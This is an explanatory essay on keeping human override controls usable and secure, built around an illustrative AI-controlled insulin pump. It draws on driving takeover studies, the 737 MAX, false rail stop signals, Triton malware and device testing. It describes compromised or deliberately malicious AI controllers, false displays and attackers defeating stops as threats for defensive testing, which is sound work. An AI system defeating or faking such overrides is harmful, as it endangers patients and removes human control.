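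The researchers chose a scenario that they expected about half the drivers to fail, so the 44% failure rate is weak evidence of how often drivers would fail on ordinary roads. It does show that 8 seconds, nearly three times the average takeover time in the literature, can be too short when the driver must also work out where the other cars are. Choosing better drivers would help only a little. A model based on driving experience and tests of memory, attention and coordination correctly predicted whether 71% of participants would succeed, compared with the 56% it would have got right by predicting success for everyone.

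### What happens after the person takes control

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses a dataset of 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance, which requires the driver to supervise throughout. Wang and Zhou reviewed the recordings and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was only following the lane or another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off.

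The measure of safety was time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The conflict typically took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter of cases remained unresolved after five seconds.

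The reason is partly mechanical. Suppose a car is closing on another at 10 metres a second with a gap of 40 metres, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the braking relative to the car ahead, the time to collision changes at a rate of

−1 + *sb*/*c*².

It keeps falling until *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*, which is 2.5 metres per second squared here. The car's log records a driver who has only touched the brake as being in control, even though she is still getting closer to a crash.

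When an insulin pump's log records "nurse suspended controller" after 32 minutes, the patient may still be in danger, because the surplus insulin is still lowering her glucose. Makers should measure the time until the hazard is under control, as well as the time to the first button press.

Wang and Zhou's results also look better than they should because the sample includes only takeovers. It can't be used to measure how often a driver should have taken over but never did. The drivers had installed special recording software or driven for the research team, so they may differ from ordinary owners.

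### Four ways in which people become worse at taking over

A person who could respond in time when the device was new may no longer be able to after a year of using it. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) summarises a guide by medical-device researchers that lists over-reliance, loss of skill and errors between operating modes among the risks of such devices. Loss of vigilance is another risk, particularly at night.

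**Over-reliance.** *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from a chatbot. The other could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with the correct advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial was small and used written cases, but it suggests that such training may not be enough to prevent automation bias.

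Time pressure probably makes this worse. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical power-grid operator who accepts a compromised assistant's unsafe recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure and there are too many alarms to investigate. Similarly, a nurse might see "glucose 12, rate 3" and move on because the numbers make sense together.

**Loss of vigilance.** People find it hard to stay attentive when nothing happens for hours, and some fall asleep. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) let 24 people sleep in a driving simulator for up to an hour, then gave them 30 seconds to take over (*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*). They made more driving errors after waking from the deeper sleep stages than when they were already awake, but their takeover times were clearly longer only after the lightest stage. Measuring takeover time alone would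 therefore have missed the impairment after deep sleep.

After deeper sleep, the participants' brain activity was still partly sleep-like, and their heart rates had risen, possibly from stress. They had slept only about four hours the night before and took over on an empty, straight road, so the result may not apply exactly to a nurse on a night shift. Aviation guidelines nevertheless recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. If the only nurse available at night is asleep on a break, that wait alone would use nearly half of the pump's 40 minutes.

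A control that does different things in different modes can cause mode confusion. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. Investigators thought the crew had most likely meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. But the autopilot was in its other descent mode, in which the same digits commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, around four times as steep.

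A badly designed pump could lead to the same mistake if one dial set the target glucose when the controller was running and the insulin rate when it was suspended. With the controller suspended, a nurse who entered 6 to set a target of 6 mmol/L would instead order 6 units an hour. That is 5 more than the patient needs, enough to lower the patient's glucose by 10 mmol/L for each hour of delivery. The two settings need separate screens and visible units, and the dose cap should also apply in manual mode unless a doctor deliberately lifts it. Car makers also differ in what a control does, and in Wang and Zhou's recordings, pressing the accelerator temporarily overrode the assistance in some vehicles and switched it off in others.

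**Loss of manual skill.** *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

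A drop of 6 percentage points is worrying, especially since the doctors were experienced. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in patients or workload could account for some of it. The period was also too short to show whether the effect would fade as doctors adapted or grow over years of use. For the pump, the skill at risk is choosing and giving insulin without the controller. Staff will need this skill most when they suspect a problem with all 20 pumps, so they have to practise it while the pumps are working.

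### The Boeing 737 MAX

The safety case for the 737 MAX included an override but assumed too much about the pilots who would use it. The system they had to override, MCAS, was conventional software, not AI. It moved the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It used only one sensor at a time, and false readings led to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

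Pilots could stop MCAS with two cut-off switches between their seats. The day before the Lion Air crash, the crew of the same aircraft used them, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots recognising the unexpected movement as a known fault and responding to it. A 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had assumed they would react within 4 seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

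In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board explained part of the difference. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor failure behind it. In the real flights, that failure also shook the control column and produced warnings about airspeed and altitude. Pilots had to find the important problem among several, and the manuals airlines first received did not describe MCAS. The Lion Air captain countered the nose-down commands more than 20 times without using the cut-off switches.

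The Ethiopian crew did use the switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand, and after they apparently restored electrical power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew took longer to decide than Boeing had assumed, and the switches alone stopped being enough sooner. Regulators accepted a remedy that included new pilot training and changes to MCAS, which now compares two sensors and no longer acts repeatedly on the same event.

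For the example pump, this means testing the takeover with everything the fault would cause. A drifted sensor may produce a false high-glucose alarm at the same time as the monitor's warning, and the two call for opposite treatments. A nurse who responds within 5 minutes when only the monitor's warning sounds may take much longer when she hears both.

### Stops that nobody uses

Some overrides fail even when the hazard is obvious and the control is simple. No rider pressed the stop button in the fatal escalator accident near Boston, but indifference does not fully explain this, given the details Perez reports. Two people briefly pulled at the trapped man before moving on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. An employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m.

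Those two riders had noticed the emergency and were willing to act, but they may not have thought of the button, or may have been unsure whether they were allowed to press it. The button already had the markings and signs required by law, so more of the same would probably not be enough. The later rescue on the same escalator, after a publicity campaign, is encouraging, but it is a single case.

Professionals also often fail to stop when clear instructions require it. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, if the approach is *unstable*, for example because the aircraft is too fast or descending too steeply when it reaches a set height. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), crews go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. In the rest, they continue to land, nearly always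 without an accident.

Those safe landings are probably part of the problem, because each one makes the rule look unnecessary. A go-around also uses fuel, takes time and has its own risks, and the pilots may have to explain it. A nurse faces similar pressures if she has answered nine false alarms and a tenth alarm sounds while she is helping another patient. Suspending the pump means doing a blood test, filling in a form and perhaps explaining to a doctor why she interrupted treatment.

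The ward can reduce this pressure by setting a rule in advance that when this alarm sounds, staff stop the pump first and then test. Because a short suspension does little harm, the hospital can tell staff that nobody will blame them for a needless stop. It should also count the alarms after which no one pressed the button, because most of these would be left out of accident reports, as are unstable approaches that end in a normal landing.

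### The case against requiring human oversight

If people are this unreliable, requiring a human overseer may do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues against them on two grounds. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's errors. Second, the policies make it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. That person can then be blamed for a failure she had no realistic chance of preventing.

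The second objection is more serious for device makers. When everyone knows a safeguard is weak, the maker is still under pressure to fix the product. But if a safety file counts "the nurse will intervene" as full protection, the maker has less reason to add a dose cap or an automatic switch.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The combination can also create new weaknesses, for instance when the handover leaves the person too little time or information. They point out that lawmakers put people in the loop for different purposes, such as correcting errors, keeping a system going when it fails, and having someone to hold responsible. A person placed there for one purpose may be useless for another. For example, requiring a nurse to sign for every insulin dose makes someone accountable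 but doesn't correct a wrong glucose reading.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) supports the concern about people's ability to take over. In its test-track experiment, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 crashed into an obstacle they were looking at, apparently because they trusted the car to deal with it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. The result is relevant to the EU AI Act, which requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on a system. Such awareness is hard to measure and may not change what people do.

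Neither work concludes that humans should be left out. Green wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want the law to specify the person's role and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. The guide that TU Dresden summarises, which covers medical devices, is compatible with these proposals. It recommends defining the users, dividing the tasks between them and the system, training people where necessary, providing a safe fallback, and watching for over-reliance once the product is in use.

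The best reply to the critics follows from these proposals. The maker should write down the person's task, limit it to what people can do in the time available, train them for it, and test whether they succeed. For the pump, this would replace several familiar but empty duties:

| Vague duty | Task that replaces it | Evidence the maker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor the AI's dosing | Do a finger-prick test every two hours and compare it with the pump's reading | Share of tests that staff complete on ordinary shifts |
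| Intervene if dosing seems unsafe | When the alarm sounds, stop the pump, test, and follow a short chart | Time from alarm to stop, including the slowest staff |
| Maintain manual competence | Set the fixed rate and give insulin without the controller | Results of repeated drills |
| Remain alert at night | None; the pump switches to the fixed rate by itself | Tests of the automatic switch |

The last row matters most. If people cannot respond within the time budget, the maker has to stop counting them as protection and provide another safeguard. User trials can then show whether people can realistically do the tasks that remain.

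This answers Green's first objection fairly well for a pump, because the tasks are short and have a clear trigger. It works less well for a car that needs constant supervision, because the driver has to stay attentive to something that almost never goes wrong, and precise wording doesn't make that easy. For such a car, it may be better to restrict where the automation operates, or to build the car so that it can stop safely without the driver.

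The second objection is harder to answer. A pump can pass its trials with two nurses on the ward, and the hospital may later run the night shift with one. The noticing time might then double without any change to the pump or its safety file. The maker should state the response time the device depends on, and the hospital should measure its own. If the alarm log shows that staff regularly take 30 minutes to reach a patient when the safety case is based on 15, the hospital needs to add staff, shorten the alarm's route to a nurse, or stop using the controller at night.

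## Keeping the override available to users and closed to attackers

A nurse who reaches the pump in time still has to be able to stop it. Rules about who may use the stop can fail in two ways. A fault, an attacker or a forgotten password can block a stop that the patient needs, or someone can trigger a stop that does harm. No rider pressed the escalator button in the fatal accident near Boston, but Perez points out that anyone can also press it for no reason.

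### What a login does to each failure

Requiring a password or staff badge keeps out pranksters and many attackers, so it reduces harmful stops. But a needed stop then depends on the nurse having an account, the badge reader working, and the pump being able to reach the server that checks the login. An agency nurse on her first shift may have no account. If accounts lock after several wrong passwords, an attacker can lock the nurse out by entering wrong passwords.

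Suppose that staff need to stop a pump urgently *n* times a year, that the login blocks a share *p* of these stops, and that each blocked stop does harm *D*. If the login also prevents *m* harmful stops a year, each doing harm *S*, it is worth having only if

*mS* > *npD*.

Suppose the ward has 40 urgent stops a year, and the login blocks one in 20 until a colleague arrives 15 minutes later. (All figures for the pump are again illustrative.) If the dose cap has failed and the controller is delivering 3 units an hour to a patient who needs 1, the delay lowers her glucose by 1 mmol/L. A needless 15-minute suspension raises it by only 0.5. The login blocks two urgent stops a year, so it would have to prevent more than four needless suspensions a year to do more good than harm, even if high glucose were as dangerous as low glucose. It probably wouldn't prevent that many, because a malicious visitor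 could pull out the tube instead.

On a faster machine, even a successful login causes a harmful delay. A robot arm moving at half a metre a second travels 2.5 metres during a five-second login.

The result changes if the command works remotely, because one person could then send thousands of harmful stops without entering a ward, so *m* may be far larger.

### Why restarting needs more proof than stopping

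A needless stop usually wastes some time, but a wrong restart can bring back the hazard. A robot may start moving while a technician is still inside its cage, or a compromised pump may resume delivering the doses an attacker set. Stopping is also urgent and takes little knowledge. The person who restarts the device usually has time to log in and ought to know why it stopped.

The same reasoning applies to limits, because raising the pump's dose cap allows later errors to be larger. A good general rule is to require credentials only for moving a device away from its safe state. A pacemaker's safe state is steady pacing, so the rule does not let a passer-by switch it off. A suspended pump is safe only for a while, so letting anyone suspend it is safe only if the alarm calls a nurse back.

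In *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Zorz (2026) interviews Davy Preuveneers, an innovation manager at the Belgian university KU Leuven, who compares the security of banks and hospitals. Banks impose a cooling-off period before anyone can change a customer's transaction limit. The pump could similarly wait ten minutes before applying a higher dose cap, with a warning on the screen, and apply a lower one immediately. This delay would matter little to most patients with high glucose.

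### Buttons and magnets

A physical control on the device can be open to anyone nearby because few people are close enough to use it. It works without a network or an account, and a remote attacker cannot press it. A child or a confused patient can press it, however, so it needs a cover that lifts without a key and an alarm that sounds when someone uses it. Its position also matters, because a stop button within a robot's reach is of little use to a person outside that area who sees an accident.

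A pacemaker can't have a button, but most can be switched to fixed-rate pacing by holding a magnet close to them. A doctor can do this without having met the patient or having the maker's programming equipment. The usual settings normally return when the magnet is removed. Permanent changes require the programming equipment, so the magnet gives access only to one safe, temporary state.

However, the device responds to any strong magnet, so in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration advised patients to keep phones and smartwatches at least six inches (15 cm) from implanted devices. A magnet typically suspends an implanted defibrillator's shocks, so the override can also block treatment for a dangerous heart rhythm. Because the magnet must be close to the device, attacking many patients at once is hard, but a patient has little protection against someone standing next to them.

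### Break-glass access

Some actions that require a login may be urgent. Hospitals already face this problem with patient records, because a patient can die if a clinician is locked out. Their solution is "break-glass" access, which Preuveneers describes as "allow first, audit afterwards". A clinician without the normal permission gets access immediately, the system records it, and someone later checks whether the clinician had a good reason.

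Break-glass access would suit a nurse who needs to start the pump's prescribed fixed rate when her badge doesn't work. It suits actions that staff can reverse, because an audit the next morning can't undo a fatal dose. The audit also deters employees more than outsiders, whom the hospital may never identify. Emergency access should therefore allow the fixed rate but leave the dose cap in place.

The audit works only if such access is rare. At ten minutes each, reviewing 30 uses a year takes five hours. If staff needed the access for each of the monitor's six alarms a day, the reviews would take 365 hours a year, and nobody would do them properly. Frequent use would also mean that the ordinary login doesn't suit the work. According to Preuveneers, hospitals have learned that people work around controls that get in their way. Ward workstations, for example, stay logged in for a whole shift,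 so a login there may prove only that someone entered a password that morning.

### Trains that strangers could stop

Poland's railway has an emergency radio signal, radio-stop, that halts every train within range. Sending it requires no credentials, which makes sense when a collision may be seconds away. But the signal can reach several kilometres, so many people far from the track can send it too.

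False emergency signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in Poland over one weekend in August 2023, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Reuters (2023) reported that they stopped another 25 the following Tuesday. In Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, the head of an association of Polish security officers says that the railway had already been recording several hundred cases a year and that people had long treated them as hooliganism.

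Polish officials have described the danger very differently. The railway's operator, PKP PLK, told Reuters that passengers were in no danger because the radio cannot affect the equipment that controls traffic. But in April 2025 officers caught a man after more than a year of such stops on bridges in Wrocław, and the internal security agency's arrest announcement, *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, refers to a risk of a large-scale transport disaster. The agency had a reason to stress the danger when announcing an arrest. Still, a stop on a bridge can be worse than one at a platform, and the operator's general statement doesn't address that.

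The long-term remedy is a digital train radio called GSM-R. Poland signed the contract for most of its network in 2018. TVN24's *W przyszłym roku pociągi przyspieszą do 250 km/h* (2025) reports that the system covered just under 10% of the network and was forecast to be completed in 2030. The infrastructure ministry (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2023) blamed the delay partly on planning errors by the main contractor, Nokia, and partly on rising prices and a partner's insolvency. It wrote this during mediation over the contract, so this is one side's account.

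The digital system can also cause false stops. A transport specialist from the same association told Industrial Cyber that trains brake when they lose the GSM-R connection, and that one control point serves far more trains than a radio-stop signal can reach. Germany has since had a failure on that scale, when its national operator halted trains across the country on 23 June 2026 (ABC News, *Trains halted across Germany because of communication system problem*, 2026). *Trains across Germany halted due to communications system failure* (Guldogan, 2026) identifies the faulty system as GSM-R, and SRF's *Störung bei Deutscher Bahn* puts the standstill at about two hours. Replacing an open signal with a central system can therefore reduce the number of false stops but make those that do occur much larger.

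### Overrides that an attacker could disable

In the United States, a similar weakness could also prevent a train from stopping. Many freight trains carry a device on the last car that receives brake commands by radio from the locomotive. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that an attacker could send false commands that could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The advisory lists ten affected devices from three manufacturers. CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw, and an attacker could not exploit it over the internet.

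The remedy is new equipment and a new protocol, which the US railway industry's association is pursuing. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says it plans no software fix and can't offer countermeasures for its products. Authentication has much less of a drawback here than at a bedside, because the two devices can prove their identity to each other automatically and the driver doesn't have to type anything before braking. The railway still has to manage the secret keys, because a lost or mismatched key could block a genuine command.

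Attackers have also targeted a safety system directly. According to the FBI, they used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and August 2017. Such controllers shut a plant down in an emergency. The US government has attributed the malware to a Russian state research institute.

An attacker who can reprogram a safety controller can stop it from shutting down the plant when a shutdown is needed. In August, some controllers instead detected a fault and shut the process down unnecessarily, which led staff to investigate.

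The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their program, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to display an alarm whenever the switch is in that position, and to remove the key and store it safely. It also advised against connecting laptops from other networks to the safety network unless staff have cleaned them of malware. This is a good model for the pump's dose cap. With a physical switch, only someone at the device can change the cap, and an alarm shows when staff have forgotten to turn the switch back.

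### Remote operators

A remote operator typically helps one device at a time, such as a driverless car stuck at roadworks. The device needs proof that a command came from her. A common scheme has four steps:

1. The operator's console creates a message with the device's number, the action, and a counter that rises with every message.
2. The console adds a code calculated from the message and a secret key.
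3. The device checks the code, its own number and the counter. The counter prevents it from accepting a copy of an old command.
4. The device acts and reports what its motor is actually doing.

Authenticating remote commands makes them hard to forge, but an expired key or a counter error can make the device reject a genuine stop. The device should therefore keep its local stop control even when it also has a remote one. The remote operator shouldn't be able to cancel a stop ordered by someone beside the device, because that person may see something the camera doesn't show.

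Designers also have to decide what the device does when its connection fails. If it stops, anyone who can interrupt the connection can stop it, but if it carries on, it runs without remote supervision. A driverless car might slow down and pull over. The pump can carry on because its bedside alarm and controls don't need the network.

### Commands to a whole fleet

A fleet-wide command reaches many devices at once, so an attacker who takes over one console could stop every pump or return control of every suspended pump to a faulty controller. Software errors can also cause widespread stops. NIK's *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), a report by Poland's state auditor, describes a supplier's software update that introduced a date error into railway control centres in March 2022. Traffic stopped on about 80% of the lines that PKP PLK manages, and the railway cancelled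 457 trains.

Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system with deliberate limits on its authority, its connections and how far the effects of a failure can spread. The idea also suits a control console. The table compares three limits for the 10,000 pumps, assuming 500 wards with 20 pumps each.

| Limit | What one compromised console can do | Cost in a real emergency |
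| --- | --- | --- |
| By device: each console controls one ward | Suspend or release 20 pumps | The maker needs 500 consoles to reach every pump |
| By rate: one pump per ward every five minutes | Suspend pumps no faster than a nurse can check them | The last pump on each ward waits 95 minutes |
| Second approval from another console | Nothing by itself | The command waits until a second person answers |

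The rate limit prevents the 100-minute queue that follows when someone suspends a whole ward at once. But if the controllers really are faulty and each pump is delivering the capped 1.5 units an hour to a patient who needs 1, the last patient gets almost 0.8 surplus units before her pump stops, which lowers her glucose by about 1.6 mmol/L.

Requiring a second approval keeps most of the speed of an override, but it protects against attackers only if the two consoles are independent. If both rely on the same login server, an attacker who controls that server can approve their own command.

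Choosing a command that does little harm if misused also helps. A fleet-wide command could suspend the learned controllers and reduce every rate above 0.8 units an hour to 0.8, instead of suspending all the pumps. A patient who needs 1 unit an hour would then see her glucose rise only slowly, as with the fixed rate. The command must not raise any lower rate, since the controller may have reduced it in response to low glucose. Each pump should also sound an alarm, because a patient held at a very low rate will soon need more insulin.

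The hospital or maker could send this command to every ward at once after a second approval. Remote suspension could stay limited to one pump at a time.

To limit only the affected devices, the maker must be able to identify them and address them separately. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Similarly, a pump maker that doesn't know which pumps have sensors from a bad batch would have to restrict all 10,000.

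### Access rules for the example pump

| Action | Who may do it | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend insulin | Anyone, without a login | Button on the pump |
| Start the prescribed fixed rate | A nurse with a badge, or break-glass access | At the bedside |
| Restart the learned controller | A nurse with a badge, who records the reason | At the bedside |
| Raise the dose cap | A doctor and a second member of staff, with a ten-minute delay | At the bedside |
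| Reduce rates or suspend one pump | Authorised staff, within the limits above | Remote console |
| Increase a dose | Nobody | Remote console |

The suspend button is hard-wired, so a failed login server cannot affect it. If a visitor presses it at night and the nurse takes 30 minutes to respond to the alarm, the patient's glucose rises by about 1 mmol/L. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a button that always works.

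For each restart, the pump's second processor should log who did it, when, why, and the result of the last finger-prick test.

The ban on remote dose increases must also cover indirect ones. Restarting the controller, changing the patient's recorded weight or installing a new model can each raise the dose without anyone asking for more insulin. The second processor should hold such changes until someone at the bedside accepts them.

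The ban also rules out raising a dose from a phone. Preuveneers, who worked on a 2008 study of phones in diabetes care, now says the first assumption he would drop is that the phone is a trusted device, because of the other software running on it. A doctor at home who wants her patient to have more insulin would have to call the ward, which takes a few minutes and requires a nurse to be free.

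## Testing that the override works

The example pump now has a stop button, a dose cap, a monitor and rules about who may do what, but nobody yet knows whether they work together. To find out, the tests need requirements that state who acts, on what signal and how quickly, which safe state the device reaches, and which parts have already failed. No test result could contradict a promise such as "staff can suspend the controller at any time".

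### One requirement for the pump

The figures here, as elsewhere for the pump, are illustrative.

| Part of the requirement | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Who acts | Any nurse on the day shift, including an agency nurse without a login |
| On what signal | The monitor's alarm |
| Action | Press the suspend button on the pump |
| Within what time | Press within 45 minutes of the alarm; motor circuit opens within 0.1 seconds of the press |
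| Safe state | No insulin until someone restarts delivery at the bedside, with a reminder alarm every 15 minutes |
| Parts that have failed | An attacker controls the AI's processor and the screen, the network is down, and the automatic switch to the fixed rate has not worked |
| Parts that still work | Dose cap, alarm, suspend button |
| Failures allowed | Fewer than 1 press in 1,000; fewer than 1 late response in 10 |

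The 45 minutes is based on how fast the patient's glucose can fall. With the cap working, she gets at most 1.5 units of insulin an hour. If she needs only 0.6 units, the surplus lowers her glucose by 1.8 mmol/L an hour, so it takes about 67 minutes to fall from 6 to 4 mmol/L. The monitor takes 10 minutes to raise the alarm, so a nurse who presses the button 45 minutes after the alarm does so about 12 minutes before the patient's glucose reaches 4.

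The 0.1-second limit is far stricter than the patient needs. It is a diagnostic, because a hard-wired circuit should open almost at once, and a delay of half a second would suggest that the command had passed through software.

Device makers easily forget to list the parts that still work. Each listed part needs its own requirement, because the override requirement fails without that part.

To test whether the override meets the requirement, engineers put a spare pump, filled with water, beside an empty bed on a working ward. They load the AI's processor with a program that requests the highest possible rate, ignores every button, and displays a glucose of 6 and a rate of 1. They unplug the network, disable the automatic switch, attach a recorder to the motor's supply wires, and trigger the alarm without warning the shift. The pump fails the test if the circuit opens late or the motor moves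 again before anyone restarts it. If the pump is still running after 45 minutes, the ward's response has failed. Because this test is expensive, engineers first run cheaper ones to find simple faults such as loose wires.

### Bench timing

The simplest test uses a pump on a bench and a recorder with one probe on the override button and another on the motor's power supply. Engineers should measure at the motor because the screen and the log can both show a stop that hasn't happened.

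A test of the stop button can mislead if it is too short. Suppose an insulin pump's motor delivers 0.05 units per step. At 1.5 units an hour, it moves once every two minutes, so a tester who presses the button and watches for ten seconds will usually see a motionless motor whether or not the stop works. Either the recorder has to show that the circuit is open, or the test has to last long enough for a running motor to move several times.

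The slowest result matters more than the average, and it may occur in only one condition. A tester who always stopped the Siemens humanoid while it stood on both feet would have recorded a stopping time that was too short. For the pump, difficult conditions include a nearly flat battery, a cold room and a software update in progress.

### Fault injection

*Fault injection* means breaking parts on purpose and trying the override. The parts that the AI and the override share are a good place to start. Engineers freeze the processor, run down the battery, cut the network and send false values to the screen, pressing the override button each time.

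They should then break parts in pairs, because a fault can go unnoticed for months and do no harm until a second part fails. Twelve parts give 12 single faults and 66 pairs. Testing all 78 in five operating conditions takes 390 runs, which an automatic rig would finish in about 33 hours at five minutes per run.

Two mistakes can invalidate an override test. The first is failing to confirm the fault. It may not be present when the tester presses the button, for example because a safety timer has already restarted the frozen processor, so the record must show that it was. The second is ending the run as soon as the motor stops, which testers tend to do. They should repair the fault and keep watching, because a pump whose processor restarts might resume delivery, much as MCAS resumed on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

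### Hardware in the loop

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the real pump, with the same processors, wiring and software that hospitals use, treats a simulated patient. A computer sends the pump glucose readings in the sensor's format, measures how far the motor turns, and uses that to calculate the patient's next reading. For a car, the real driving computer receives artificial camera images, and its steering and braking commands move a simulated vehicle.

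This lets engineers test the override in situations that would kill a real patient. It also shows whether the stop comes early enough to prevent harm, which bench timing cannot show. The drawback is that the hardware runs in real time, so 20 pumps running around the clock would need 50 days to complete 3,000 eight-hour nights.

The result's reliability depends on how realistic the simulated patient is. The delivery robot described earlier stayed within its limit until the simulator included wheel slip and sensor noise. The pump's testers should likewise simulate patients who respond twice as strongly to insulin, sensors that stick at one value, and unrecorded meals.

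### The worst output and the false display

A well-trained controller might run for years without issuing an extreme command, so testing the override with that controller mostly covers easy cases. Engineers can instead replace the controller with a small program that sends the most harmful command the interface permits. If the override doesn't depend on the AI, it should still work during this test.

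Suppose the link between the pump's two processors can carry commands for any rate up to 25 units an hour. A working dose cap limits the patient to 1.5. If the cap has failed, she can get the full 25, when she normally needs 1, and within four minutes she has enough surplus insulin to lower her glucose from 6 to 3. No nurse could respond in time. The 45-minute allowance depends entirely on the cap, so the maker should test it at least as thoroughly as the button. It would be better still to fit a motor that can't deliver 25 units an hour.

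A request for exactly 1.5 units can be more dangerous than a larger one, because it stays within the cap and never triggers the alarm for exceeding it. Requests for zero units are harmful if they continue all night. Engineers can search for bad sequences by trying many of them on the simulated patient and keeping those that lower her glucose furthest before any alarm sounds. Fuzzing, part of the developer's security testing, covers malformed messages.

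The next runs use a false display. In one, the screen shows "suspended" while the motor keeps turning, and the testers check whether a nurse notices the light wired to the motor current. In another, the screen shows normal values while the alarm sounds. If most nurses believe the screen, the maker needs to change the design. A printed label beside the button ("Alarm? Stop first, then test") would help, since an attacker can't rewrite it remotely.

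These runs should also include the other alarms that the fault would set off, which Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out.

### Trials with representative users

The runs with a false display already need real nurses. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the US regulator FDA, explains how to organise such trials. Participants should represent the intended users and work with the final design. They should perform every *critical task*, one where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. Conditions should be realistic, which may mean dim light, several alarms at once, or other work. FDA rules out asking participants to think aloud, because nobody uses a device that way, and it excludes the maker's own employees except in rare cases.

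Overrides are easy to leave out of a trial because people seldom use them. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider rare situations where a mistake could cause serious harm, and these include almost every use of an override.

People forget their training over time, so the trial should not follow it immediately. FDA accepts a gap of an hour in some cases and suggests a day or more in others. Even a day seems too short to show whether a nurse who learns the stop procedure in January and first needs it in November will remember it. The maker could train a group, wait several months, and then test them.

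Speed counts as a measure of success only if it matters clinically and the maker declares this beforehand, so the pump's protocol should state the time limit. The protocol should also define a *close call*, in which a nurse presses the wrong button, notices, and recovers. FDA wants makers to record close calls and interview participants about them afterwards.

In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a genuine warning that a device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms. The pump poses a similar risk because about nine in ten of its monitor's alarms are false, so a realistic trial needs several false alarms before the real one.

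A participant's first attempt matters most. For over-the-counter defibrillators, FDA wants each participant tested in only one session, because further attempts would be irrelevant in a real emergency. The same reasoning applies to the pump's alarm, since a nurse who has already encountered it that morning will expect it the second time.

### Drills after installation

A laboratory trial can show whether a nurse presses the right button once she reaches the pump, but not how long she takes to get there, which depends on the ward's layout, staffing and noise. The hospital has to measure that time itself by running unannounced drills with the spare pump beside an empty bed. A full drill continues after the nurse presses the button, with a finger-prick test, a switch to the fixed rate and an injection given to a training dummy.

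Some drills should take place at night, with agency staff, or with the network switched off. Someone must cover the real patients during the drill, and the organiser must be able to cancel it if a patient needs help. Hospitals should send the results to the maker, including those from drills where staff responded slowly. With one drill a month on each of 500 wards, the maker would receive 6,000 results a year.

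### What a run without failures proves

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* trials in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, at least one failure would have occurred more than 95% of the time. In the table, the bench rig presses the button every 10 seconds and each nurse trial takes two hours of staff time.

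| Trials, all successful | Failure rates ruled out | Time on the bench rig | Staff time for nurse trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Above 18% | 2.5 minutes | 30 hours |
| 29 | Above 10% | 5 minutes | 58 hours |
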